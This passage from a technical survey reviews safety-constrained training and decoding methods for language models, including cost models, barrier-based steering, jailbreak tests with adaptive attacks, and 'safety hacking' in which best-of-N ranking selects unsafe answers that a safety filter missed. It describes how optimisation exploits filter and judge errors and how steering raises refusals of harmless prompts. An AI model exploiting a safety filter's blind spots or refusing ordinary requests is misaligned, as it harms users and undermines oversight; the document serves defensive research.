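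In a separate test, Pandit and colleagues used both cost models to score 1,000 answers from a model trained with *Safe RLHF*, and human experts reviewed the answers that each cost model accepted. The replacement cost model accepted 786, of which 72 (9.2%) were unsafe. The old one accepted only 94, of which 8 (8.5%) were unsafe. The share of unsafe answers was therefore about the same, but the old cost model rejected hundreds of safe answers, so a language model trained against it has little incentive to give them.

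#### Separating the cost model from the training objective

Pandit and colleagues also changed the training objective, replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on average cost above the limit. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and asked human evaluators to judge the models' answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
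|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Replacement | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Replacement | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The replacement cost model alone raised the safe share by 11 points and the fixed penalty alone raised it by 6, but together they raised it by almost 30. This interaction makes it difficult to attribute the gain to the cost model's accuracy alone. The replacement's scores fall between 0 and 1, while the old model's can be large negative numbers, so swapping the models also changes the strength of the penalty and the credit given to safe answers.

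Dai and colleagues had tried something similar and reached the opposite conclusion. When they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss. The training data may explain the difference. Pandit and colleagues wrote or selected most of their examples to include attacks and misleading keywords, and drew their evaluation prompts from the same collection. This gave their classifier an advantage that it might not have on other tests.

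The size of the improvement also depended on the judge. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, the replacement cost model rated 106 of the new language model's answers safe, compared with 22 from the *Safe RLHF* model. The cost model was not an independent judge, because it had supplied the new model's training signal. Human evaluators compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, and found the new one more harmless in 58% of cases and less harmless in 39%. This is a much smaller advantage, although the two tests used different prompts and asked the judges different questions.

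#### Choosing the best of ten answers

Pandit and colleagues then added selection after training. For each of 80 prompts they drew 10 answers from each trained model and returned the one with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\; c(x,y) - d).$$

A human expert judged the selected answers. With the new language model and cost model, 76 of the 80 answers were safe (95%), and 73 were both safe and helpful. With the models from *Safe RLHF*, 49 were safe (61%), and 44 were both safe and helpful. The expert's judgments were separate from the formulas used for selection and training, but human experts in the same project labeled the cost model's training data, so the expert's judgments and the cost model may reflect the same strict definition of harm.

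These figures do not show that drawing ten answers made either system safer. In the earlier comparison, which apparently used other prompts from the same collection, human evaluators judged 93.6% and 64.0% of the systems' single answers safe. Those percentages are close to the ones here, so most of the difference between the systems seems to have existed before selection. An experiment that drew both one and ten answers to the same prompts would settle whether drawing ten improves safety.

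*Safe RLHF* lost little helpfulness here. The expert judged 76 of its 80 selected answers helpful, three more than for the new system. Most of its failures were answers that gave useful help with harmful requests. This is odd because its cost model supposedly rejects almost everything, but a penalty can produce this result. If all ten answers have positive costs, the choice depends on the size of those costs and on the rewards, and the least penalized answer can still be harmful.

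### Training on human judgments without a cost model

Two theoretical papers remove the learned cost model. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) ask people during training which of two conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single conversation is acceptable. The algorithm converts the proportions of answers directly into differences in reward or harmlessness.

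It does this by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. If 80% of evaluators find a conversation acceptable, its harmlessness is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ above the required minimum. If half do, its harmlessness equals the minimum. The paper also allows other formulas, but the developer must know which one is correct.

Liu and colleagues use these estimates in two algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier. The first estimates how much better each possible response is than the model's average response. The second changes the model's parameters slightly in a random direction, and people then compare conversations from before and after the change. If they prefer the changed version, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction.

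Both algorithms provably approach the best policy within the safety limit, at a rate polynomial in the number of updates, the length of the conversations and the number of questions. The proofs cover policies with a separate adjustable number for every response to every possible conversation, which no language model has because there are far too many possible conversations.

Removing the cost model prevents training from exploiting that model's errors, but errors in human judgment remain. The theory assumes that people's answers vary at random around the truth, so asking more people averages out the mistakes. But if most evaluators overlook a subtle danger, the algorithm treats the dangerous response as safe. Because these evaluators' judgments are used in training, an independent check would need different people or a different evaluation method.

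#### Staying within the limit during training

An algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier typically exceeds the safety limit for a while, until the multiplier grows large enough to enforce it. That may be harmless in a simulation, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people have to read the model's answers during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version of the model used in training to meet the limit, including the slightly changed versions used only for comparison.

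They use a log barrier. Let $m_i$ be the model's margin on constraint $i$, meaning its expected harmlessness minus the required minimum. The algorithm maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \eta \sum_i \log m_i$$

for a small constant $\eta$. The slope of each barrier term is $\eta/m_i$, so it becomes steeper as the margin shrinks. With $\eta = 0.01$, the slope is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.001. Close to the limit, the barrier outweighs almost any gain in reward.

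The barrier alone is not enough, because people's answers give only a noisy estimate of the margin, and one large step could take the model past the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore use the lower end of a confidence interval for the margin. They also keep each step short enough that the model stays within the limit even if the estimates are off by the largest plausible amount.

The original and the changed model generate the two answers in a pair with the same random numbers, which reduces noise in the comparisons. Their text is therefore identical until they first choose different tokens. Most small changes to the parameters produce no difference in the text, so the differences that do appear carry more information about the change.

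The resulting theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every version of the model used in training satisfies every constraint. The constraints apply to expected harmlessness, so a version that satisfies them can still give an evaluator a harmful answer. Training must also start from a model that already meets the limit by some margin. Alpaca-7B would not have qualified under a limit of zero, because its average learned cost in the rectified-training experiment was 6.24.

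Chen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial decision problem and on a language-model task. The method kept a positive margin from the limit throughout, whereas a method with a Lagrange multiplier repeatedly crossed the limit but got closer to the best possible reward.

The larger obstacle is the number of questions for people. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for a model with $p$ parameters and a final error of $\varepsilon$ is

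$$\varepsilon^{-8} + p^5\, \varepsilon^{-7}.$$

For an error of 0.1 and only 10 parameters, this upper bound is about a trillion judgments. A practical run may need far fewer, but the bound does not show that people could supply enough judgments to train a model with billions of parameters.

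## Experiments that constrain a frozen language model

Methods that constrain selection or decoding don't change the model's weights, so a developer can add them to a finished model and change the limit later. Five of the six methods in the table below were discussed earlier with the proofs. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces the sixth, SITAlign, which maximizes one reward while keeping the expected value of each of the others above a minimum. For each token, SITAlign takes ten likely candidates, samples continuations of each to predict the finished answer's rewards, and weights the candidates using a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint.

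| Method | Base model | Level | Safety signal | Judge of safety | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard | Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B-v3 | Block | Cost model from *Safe RLHF* | The same cost model | 91.04% and 100% of answers within budget |
| SITAlign | Zephyr-7B-β | Token | Harmlessness reward model | GPT-4 | Helpfulness win-tie rate 22.3 points above a weighted method |
| LARA | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B | Answer, token | Cost model trained on BeaverTails | Beaver cost model, GPT-4o-mini | Best frozen-model method, behind *Safe RLHF* |
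| Value-filtered decoding | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Token | Network trained on labels from Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless answers up from 76–86% to about 93% |
| BarrierSteer | Four models, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Token | Learned barrier functions | HarmBench classifier | Known attacks succeed at most 1.3% of the time |
| Barrier Lyapunov filter | Simulated two-token transformer | Token | Toxicity classifier | The same classifier | No test on a language model |

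The cost model that guided InferenceGuard's search also judged its results, so the reported percentages measure how well the search satisfied that model. In value-filtered decoding, Llama-3.1-8B both labeled the training data and judged the results. BarrierSteer may have the same overlap, because Tran and colleagues write that its training labels come from people or automated classifiers, and the classifier they cite also judged their results. In SITAlign, GPT-4's judgments set the limit, although GPT-4 did not choose the answers. Only LARA's evaluation includes a judge that had no part in training, selection or setting the limit. That judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced the most awkward result of the group.

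### A budget for every answer

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with the method from *Safe RLHF*. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They counted an answer as safe if its accumulated cost stayed within a budget of 10.

The experiments compare InferenceGuard with adapted versions of several existing methods. Some subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward (5 times the cost in the table below). Others apply InferenceGuard's budget rule, which heavily penalizes any text whose cost exceeds the budget. Beam search here extends 128 continuations in parallel and keeps the best quarter after each block.

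| Method | Alpaca: reward | Within budget | Seconds | Beaver: reward | Within budget | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200, fixed penalty | 5.25 | 54.2% | 58 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best-of-200, budget rule | 7.51 | 60.1% | 58 | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search, budget rule | 8.29 | 58.9% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | 88.1% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
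| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

On Beaver, nearly every method with the budget rule did well, and InferenceGuard gained the last few points with almost no loss of reward. Alpaca was harder. The critic, the network that predicts how an unfinished answer will end, added only 3 points there. InferenceGuard made most of its gain over beam search without the critic, probably through its single retry of a failed block, which bars every token that a failed continuation used at the same position. Doubling the width of the beam search to 256 raised its rate only to 61.8%, and the wider search took longer than InferenceGuard.

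After 128 failures, the retry rules out most of the wording that the model would naturally choose. Reward fell from 8.29 with beam search to 7.08, and one of the published refusals includes the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". A cost model trained on ordinary answers may also be less reliable on such text, and checking this would have required an independent judge.

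Some comparison methods reached a high safety rate with useless text. ARGS, a method that picks each token by its probability plus a weighted reward, stayed within budget on 81.6% of Alpaca's answers when it used only the cost model. Its average reward was 0.19. Asked how to attack a bank's computers, it began "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge" and continued in the same way. The cost model scored this answer as harmless, but it was also unhelpful.

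The results also show the difference between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of each answer. With a penalty of 5, best-of-500 had an average cost of −1.27 on Alpaca, slightly better than the −1.01 of InferenceGuard with the critic. Yet only 52% of its answers stayed within budget, compared with 91% for InferenceGuard. This is expected, because the penalty was not designed to keep every answer within budget. Ji and colleagues also fixed the penalty in advance instead of calibrating it, so the experiment is weak evidence against multipliers in general.

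On the older V100 graphics processors used in the experiment, InferenceGuard took about 65 times as long as ordinary generation to produce an answer with Alpaca, and about 33 times as long with Beaver.

### Where the limit comes from

To set SITAlign's minimum harmlessness score, the researchers generated 20 answers per prompt with Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, and scored them with a harmlessness reward model. Scores ranged from −36 to 0, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The researchers divided this range into six equal parts and asked GPT-4 which answers in each part were harmless. They set the minimum at −12 because GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least that high to be harmless.

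By the same measurement, up to about one in ten answers above the line were harmful. That estimate is for Zephyr's ordinary answers, and steering towards helpfulness could raise the share. The constraint also limits only the expected score, so a single answer can still score below −12.

GPT-4 then rated the answers from SITAlign and the baseline model from 1 to 10. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which a method's answer scores at least as high as the baseline's. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percentage points higher than that of multi-objective decoding (MOD), which maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, but MOD did better on harmlessness. Because the methods balanced the two goals differently, a fairer test would have adjusted MOD's weights until both were equally harmless.

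The harmlessness requirement was also loose. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes −12 as the minimum that gave a harmlessness win-tie rate of 50%, which means GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answer as less harmless than the baseline's in the other half of the comparisons. Raising the minimum above −12 reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness improved only a little before levelling off. The paper takes this as a sign that meeting a threshold is enough. MOD's higher harmlessness ratings suggest instead that safer answers were attainable but SITAlign's approximations did not find them.

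For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on ordinary instructions, then trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. They set the limit on average cost at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because Llama's answers already had a lower average cost. LARA therefore requires researchers to set a limit by hand instead of a weight. The limit is hard to interpret because the cost model was trained only on comparisons, so its scores have no fixed zero point.

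To find the multiplier, they used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 answers each. They resampled the prompts 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and picked the value at the 97.5th percentile. A sweep for Llama shows what this multiplier could achieve with best-of-20:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
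| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No feasible value | – |

Selection could lower the average cost by at most about 1 point. A small multiplier was enough for most of that reduction, but tightening the limit from −4 to −4.5 raised the multiplier nearly thirtyfold, to 17.37. With a multiplier that large, the ranking depends almost entirely on estimated cost, which favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

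Chittepu and colleagues call the limit of −5 infeasible for the base model. Their calibration shows only that the limit could not be met with 20 stored answers per prompt, because no multiplier can select an answer that is not in the set. More draws might include answers with a lower cost. Still, selection can only choose among answers that the frozen model already tends to write, so a developer who needs a much lower cost will have to retrain it.

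### Two judges, two results

The sweep measures cost on the scale of the cost model that selected the answers. To compare LARA with other methods, Chittepu and colleagues used two other judges to score answers to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts. The first was the pair of Beaver reward and cost models from the *Safe RLHF* project. The second was GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately from 1 to 10.

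On the Beaver scores, the results for Llama matched the theory's predictions. Best-of-20 without a penalty gave very harmful answers. The calibrated multiplier of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, while a multiplier of 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. LARA scored higher on helpfulness than SafeDPO, a training method that adds safety labels to DPO, and nearly as well on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* did best overall. It also came first in GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which put LARA about level with SafeDPO.

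However, GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-20 outputs about the same for helpfulness and harmlessness whether the penalty multiplier was zero, calibrated or excessive.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this result to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which they conclude tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality. Across all methods and multipliers, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver models. If a higher multiplier makes answers safer but less helpful, the two changes would then cancel out in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The researchers recommend using the Beaver models to check the constraint and the trade-off, and GPT-4o-mini as a supplementary measure of quality.

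This is plausible but leaves a good deal unexplained. In the three token-level methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings rose as the multiplier increased, so it could detect this kind of change. The correlation may also partly reflect the choice of methods, since a decoder that writes badly can get low ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness even from a judge that distinguishes the two well. With a correlation of 0.73, helpfulness also leaves almost half of the variance in the harmlessness ratings unexplained.

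A low correlation also does not show that the Beaver models are accurate. They were trained on separate labels for helpfulness and harm, so their scores would diverge even if the cost scores were systematically wrong.

A less favorable explanation is that the constraint mainly improves scores from cost models similar to its own. LARA's cost model learned from BeaverTails labels, and the researchers who collected those labels overlap with those who trained the Beaver cost model. If both models penalize the same alarming words or miss the same subtle harms, outputs selected with one will score well on the other. GPT-4's judgment of *Safe RLHF* also differed from a related cost model's in Peng and colleagues' training experiment.

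It is also possible that the effect was real but small. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average score from LARA's own cost model by 0.63. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two answers differ by that much, people would judge the lower-scoring one less harmful in about 65% of comparisons. Such a difference could easily go unnoticed in average ratings on a ten-point scale.

The published figures cannot settle this, but having people compare answers selected with multipliers of 0 and 0.6 on harmlessness alone could. The Beaver models are a reasonable check that the multiplier shifts the trade-off in the intended direction, but weak evidence that the answers became safer. Qwen adds little because its evaluation used only 256 prompts.

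### Sparing the answers that were already safe

A constraint that alters every answer can make a model worse for the many people whose requests are harmless. Value-filtered decoding is designed to limit this by capping the share of safe answers that the filter changes. Einbinder and colleagues compared it with controlled decoding, which reweights every token by its predicted safety.

The next table gives the results of one experiment. HH-RLHF is a dataset of conversations from Anthropic.

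| Prompts | Safe answers the filter may disturb | Harmless: no filter | Value filter | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% |

The filter improved harmlessness on all three datasets, but its settings allowed many needless interventions. Einbinder and colleagues report that the actual rate of needless interventions stays close to the permitted rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter would therefore have rejected at least one token in most of the answers that were already safe. Rejecting one token may not change an answer much, and across their experiments the filtered answers stayed closer in meaning to the base model's answers than the other methods' answers did.

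The value filter's advantage over controlled decoding in the table is partly due to the settings. Controlled decoding ran at a strength of 0.2, the lowest of the five that Einbinder and colleagues tried elsewhere. They chose it so that both methods would constrain predicted safety to a similar degree, which suits a test of robustness but not a comparison of how safe each method can be. In their broader comparison, which varied the strength of every method, the value filter balanced safety and similarity to the base model better than the other methods did, and its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than theirs.

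The robustness test added random noise to the safety predictions at every token. Even when the noise had twice the standard deviation of the predictions within an answer, 87.5% to 94.5% of the filtered answers were harmless, still more than without a filter. The filter beat controlled decoding in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. If the predictions barely vary within a typical answer, noise on that scale will seldom push a token across the threshold, so the test may be milder than it sounds. It also covers only random errors, not those of a network that consistently mistakes one kind of harmful answer for a safe one. The evaluation might miss such a mistake, because Llama-3.1-8B both supplied the labels and judged the answers.

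### Jailbreaks and the price of stronger steering

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer against attempts to make the model comply with harmful requests. They used 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to train the barriers and 80 others to test them. They disguised the requests with nine attack methods, some automated and some written by people. They used the same nine methods in training and testing, so this part of the experiment covers new requests but not new kinds of attack. A tenth, adaptive attack, used only in testing, searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

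| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% to 0% | 70% to 53% | 28.0% to 32.0% | 74.2% to 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% to 0.8% | 74% to 19.6% | 20.4% to 21.0% | 64.2% to 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% to 1.3% | 72% to 1.6% | 41.6% to 43.4% | 20.9% to 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% to 0.7% | 62% to 24.8% | 27.6% to 29.4% | 24.9% to 13.0% |

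The known attacks almost stopped working on all four models. The adaptive attack better represents real opponents, and results against it ranged from excellent on Llama-2 to poor on Gemma. The Gemma results also had a standard deviation of 23 points over five training runs. Directional ablation, a cruder method that removes one fixed direction from the hidden state, cut the adaptive attack's success on Gemma to 32%, but it had much worse side effects. Gemma's math score fell from 74.2% to 49.5%, and its refusals of harmless prompts rose to 43.2%.

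BarrierSteer barely affected general knowledge or refusals, but Qwen's math score fell by almost half. The score was just as low with a tenth of the steering strength, and three competing methods that modify the hidden state also scored between 12% and 13%. Something common to these runs, perhaps a detail of the test set-up, therefore seems a likelier cause than the steering itself. Still, the drop does not fit Tran and colleagues' general claim that BarrierSteer preserves the model's usefulness.

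Stronger steering can stop more adaptive attacks, but it can also make the model much less useful. On Qwen, a tenfold increase in strength cut the attacks' success rate from 24.8% to 12.7% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 60%. At 100 times the strength, the attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. An operator could choose any of these settings without retraining the model, but none of them provided strong protection while maintaining normal service.

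A further experiment combined 14 barriers, each trained on a different category of harm. Qwen gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 combined. When the combined barriers were linear instead of neural networks, the rate was 2.9%. Linear barriers therefore achieved most of the improvement, and neural networks removed about two thirds of the remaining harmful answers.

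### Whole answers or single tokens

Chittepu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they used the same kind of combined score for best-of-20 and for three token-level decoders. By the Beaver scores, all three decoders were less helpful than the unmodified reference model, though also less harmful. Best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of them.

The differences among the decoders suggest that performance depends on how each one scores unfinished text. ARGS uses a model trained on complete answers. PARGS trains its scorer on fragments but gives every fragment the label of the whole answer. CD-Q, which did best of the three, predicts the reward that the finished answer will earn. Value-filtered decoding makes the same kind of prediction, which may help explain why its answers stayed helpful.

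Whole-answer selection has its own weakness when good answers are rare. On Alpaca, where 70% of ordinary answers went over the budget, InferenceGuard with 128 continuations kept 88% of its answers within budget even without the critic. Best-of-500 under the same rule managed only 66%. On the safer Beaver model, the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points. Searching in the middle of an answer therefore seems worthwhile mainly for models that seldom write an acceptable answer unaided. (The settings for best-of-N list a width of 32 tokens, so this baseline may itself have worked in blocks, which would make the comparison less clean.)

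The delays vary widely. Best-of-20 generates 20 answers, although a server can do so in parallel. BarrierSteer generates only one answer and adds 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects, or about half a second if it corrects all of a 200-token answer. SaP, its closest competitor, needs 140 to 191 milliseconds per corrected token because it solves an optimization problem each time. Einbinder and colleagues describe their filter as about as fast as the other decoding methods they tested. For the barrier Lyapunov filter, Singh and colleagues estimate that each step takes a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the model's equations once. They also calculate how large a disturbance the filter could withstand, but they present that figure as a property of the mathematical model and have not tested it.

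Speed and safety rates from different papers can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments used different prompts, models and definitions of a safe answer. No experiment has compared either BarrierSteer or value-filtered decoding with best-of-N on the same prompts. That comparison would be useful because best-of-N with a safety filter is the simplest of these methods to build and the easiest to check.

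## Experiments that check the safety filter with an independent judge

Filtering and ranking many answers can exploit errors in both the filter and the reward model, so neither can be used to check whether the returned answers are safe. Wachi and colleagues therefore used a third model as an independent judge when they tested constrained best-of-N on a language model.

The harmful requests came from three public collections, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Removing duplicates left 714 test prompts and 179 calibration prompts. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, generated 256 answers of up to 512 tokens. An answer passed the filter if Llama Guard 3 gave it a safety score of at least 0.95. Beaver, a reward model from the *Safe RLHF* project, then ranked the accepted answers. The judge was the HarmBench classifier, which took no part in filtering or ranking.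 An answer counted as safety hacking if the system returned it and the judge classified it as unsafe.

The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw per prompt to 13.4% with 256 draws. Each percentage has a standard error of roughly one point, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The answers' Beaver rewards rose with N, as intended, but ratings from a second judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, fell. These ratings combine safety and usefulness. They are harder to interpret because the rubric gives zero to both useless and unsafe answers, and the paper's description does not specify how to score a refusal of a harmful request.

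### Two ways to return an unsafe answer

Constrained best-of-N returns an unsafe answer either because no safe answer passed the filter or because an unsafe one outscored every safe one. At 256 draws, 13.4% of the answered prompts received an unsafe answer, 1.6% for the first reason and 11.7% for the second (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). With a single draw, the figure was 9.1%, all for the first reason, since there was no other answer to outscore.

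A random choice among the accepted answers would also shift failures from the first case to the second, because a larger sample is more likely to include a safe answer. The shift alone therefore does not prove that ranking does harm. Better evidence is that constrained best-of-N had a higher unsafe share than random choice, and the gap widened as N grew.

To isolate the effect of ranking, Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. In a separate test, they kept Beaver but replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma 2B, a small safety filter from Google.

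| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, 1 draw | Unsafe, 256 draws | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns are for 256 draws. With Skywork, more draws made the output safer, although the filter had let the same unsafe answers through. The distribution of rewards matched the theory's explanation. Among the accepted answers, unsafe ones were more likely than safe ones to reach high rewards with Beaver, and less likely with Skywork.

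A likely reason is that Beaver was trained to score only helpfulness and was meant to work alongside a cost model. When a filter replaces that cost model and misses a harmful answer, little in Beaver's training would lead it to rank that answer low. A general preference model such as Skywork may have learned to favour refusals. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, removing safety from the reward model leaves the filter as the only protection.

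### What the results confirm and correct

The experiment supports the theory's central claim that a filter's error rate does not determine how safe the selected answers are. Unlike the theorems and the toy simulation, it also shows that searching harder behind an imperfect filter does not always make the output less safe, and that the damage can be moderate when it does. In the simulation, nearly every returned answer was unsafe at 8,192 draws, whereas here eight doublings of N raised the share of unsafe answers by about four percentage points. The limit theorem does not give the number of draws at which hacking becomes almost certain, and the favourable trend with Skywork could still reverse beyond 256 draws.

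Pessimistic sampling, which limits how strongly selection favours high rewards, stayed closer to random choice than best-of-N did when Beaver was used for ranking. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. The difference is about 13 prompts and could be due to chance. Its direction makes sense, though, because a rule that limits the effect of a harmful ranking also limits the effect of a helpful one.

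For the ShieldGemma test, Wachi and colleagues used the calibration prompts to choose a threshold of 0.8176. ShieldGemma accepted 82.4% of the answers at that threshold, close to the 83.0% that Llama Guard had accepted. Using 0.95 for both filters would not have made them equally strict. For example, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which proposes a new safety filter and compares it with existing ones, reports an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8 for ShieldGemma 2B.

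The increase with ShieldGemma was only 2.7 points, and the two rates had standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The reported figures imply that both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter on about 39% of the answered prompts. An unsafe answer had the highest reward on 35% of those prompts, so the highest-reward answer was still usually safe.

More draws also reduced the share of prompts with no accepted answer, from 14.2% to 1.3%. The reported rates exclude those prompts, so they understate the increase in unsafe answers that a user who sends harmful requests would see. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

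### How far the results generalize

All the test prompts were adversarial. Ordinary users seldom ask for help with a crime, so the percentages do not estimate how often a public chatbot would return something harmful. They also come from only one generator, and a model that refused more reliably would give the filter fewer chances to err.

The judge also makes mistakes, and selection can amplify them. If the HarmBench classifier tends to flag harmless answers that are long and detailed, and Beaver scores detailed answers higher, the measured unsafe share would rise with N even if true safety did not change. Llama Guard and this version of the HarmBench classifier may also miss some of the same harms, since both are built on Llama models, and the experiment would count those answers as safe. Wachi and colleagues do not treat either judge as ground truth. People could check the result by labelling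 a few hundred of the answers returned at 1 and at 256 draws.

The robot experiment of Khattar and colleagues gives some independent support. The verifier also missed more unsafe movements as the number of proposals rose, and the simulator provided the ground truth about which movements were unsafe.

### Choosing the settings from labelled examples

A developer cannot work out from a threshold of 0.95 or 0.8176 how many unsafe answers will get through. The developer can instead collect labelled examples, count the filter's errors and choose the threshold accordingly. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for doing this with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample, however inaccurate the filter is. If the filter is poor, these methods reject more answers to keep the guarantee.

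*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) applied the idea to a pipeline that samples several answers to a question and then filters them, much like constrained best-of-N. The goal was correctness, not safety. The system returns a set of answers and fails if none of them is correct.

The first step chooses the number of draws $s$. On $n$ calibration questions with known answers, let $m(s)$ be the number for which none of the $s$ draws is correct. The true failure rate could be higher than $m(s)/n$, so the method computes the highest rate that is still compatible with the data:

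$$R^+(s) = \sup\left\{R : P[\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le m(s)] \ge \delta\right\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, 30 failures in 1,000 questions give a measured rate of 3% and an upper bound of about 4%. The method chooses the smallest $s$ whose upper bound is at most a chosen risk $\alpha$. If the bound still exceeds $\alpha$ at the maximum number of draws, the method abstains.

The second step removes unreliable answers, using the probabilities the language model gave to its own tokens as a measure of uncertainty. It considers only the $n'$ calibration questions for which at least one draw was correct. If a threshold $t$ removes every correct answer to $k(t)$ of them, the method picks the strictest threshold that satisfies

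$$\frac{k(t) + 1}{n' + 1} \le \beta.$$

The added 1 counts the next, unseen question as a possible failure. Together, the steps limit the failure rate to $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta$, which is 9.75% when both risks are 5%.

Wang and colleagues tested five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The error rates below are the lowest and highest averages among the five.

| Question set | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Limit on failures | Measured failures |
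|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 7.7–8.9% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 40% | 43% | 41.0–42.3% |
| CoQA | 25% | 5% | 28.75% | 23.5–27.6% |
| CoQA | 25% | 40% | 55% | 51.4–54.0% |

The averages stayed below the limits without being needlessly low. An earlier method, TRON, ignored questions that the model could not answer within the allowed draws. With a target of 3%, it failed on more than 6% of TriviaQA questions for one model.

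The paper claims that the combined limit holds with 95% confidence for a developer's particular calibration set. The second step supports only a weaker claim, because conformal risk control bounds the error *on average* over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error exceeds $\beta$.

### From correct answers to harm

*SAFER* counts a returned set as a success if it contains at least one correct answer, so more draws can only help its first step. This does not directly give a safety guarantee, because a single harmful answer makes the set unsafe and more draws give the filter more chances to miss one.

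Several papers from 2026 put the limit on harm itself. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, do this for agents that operate a phone. A risk model gives each proposed tap or swipe a score $s_i$, and the agent acts only if the score is at most $\tau$. From $n$ labelled actions, the method finds the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{action } i \text{ is harmful and } s_i \le \tau\}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

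This limits the share of *proposed* actions that are both harmful and executed. If the limit is 1% and the agent executes only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the executed actions can be harmful. Feng and colleagues' interpretation that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average therefore does not follow from the limit.

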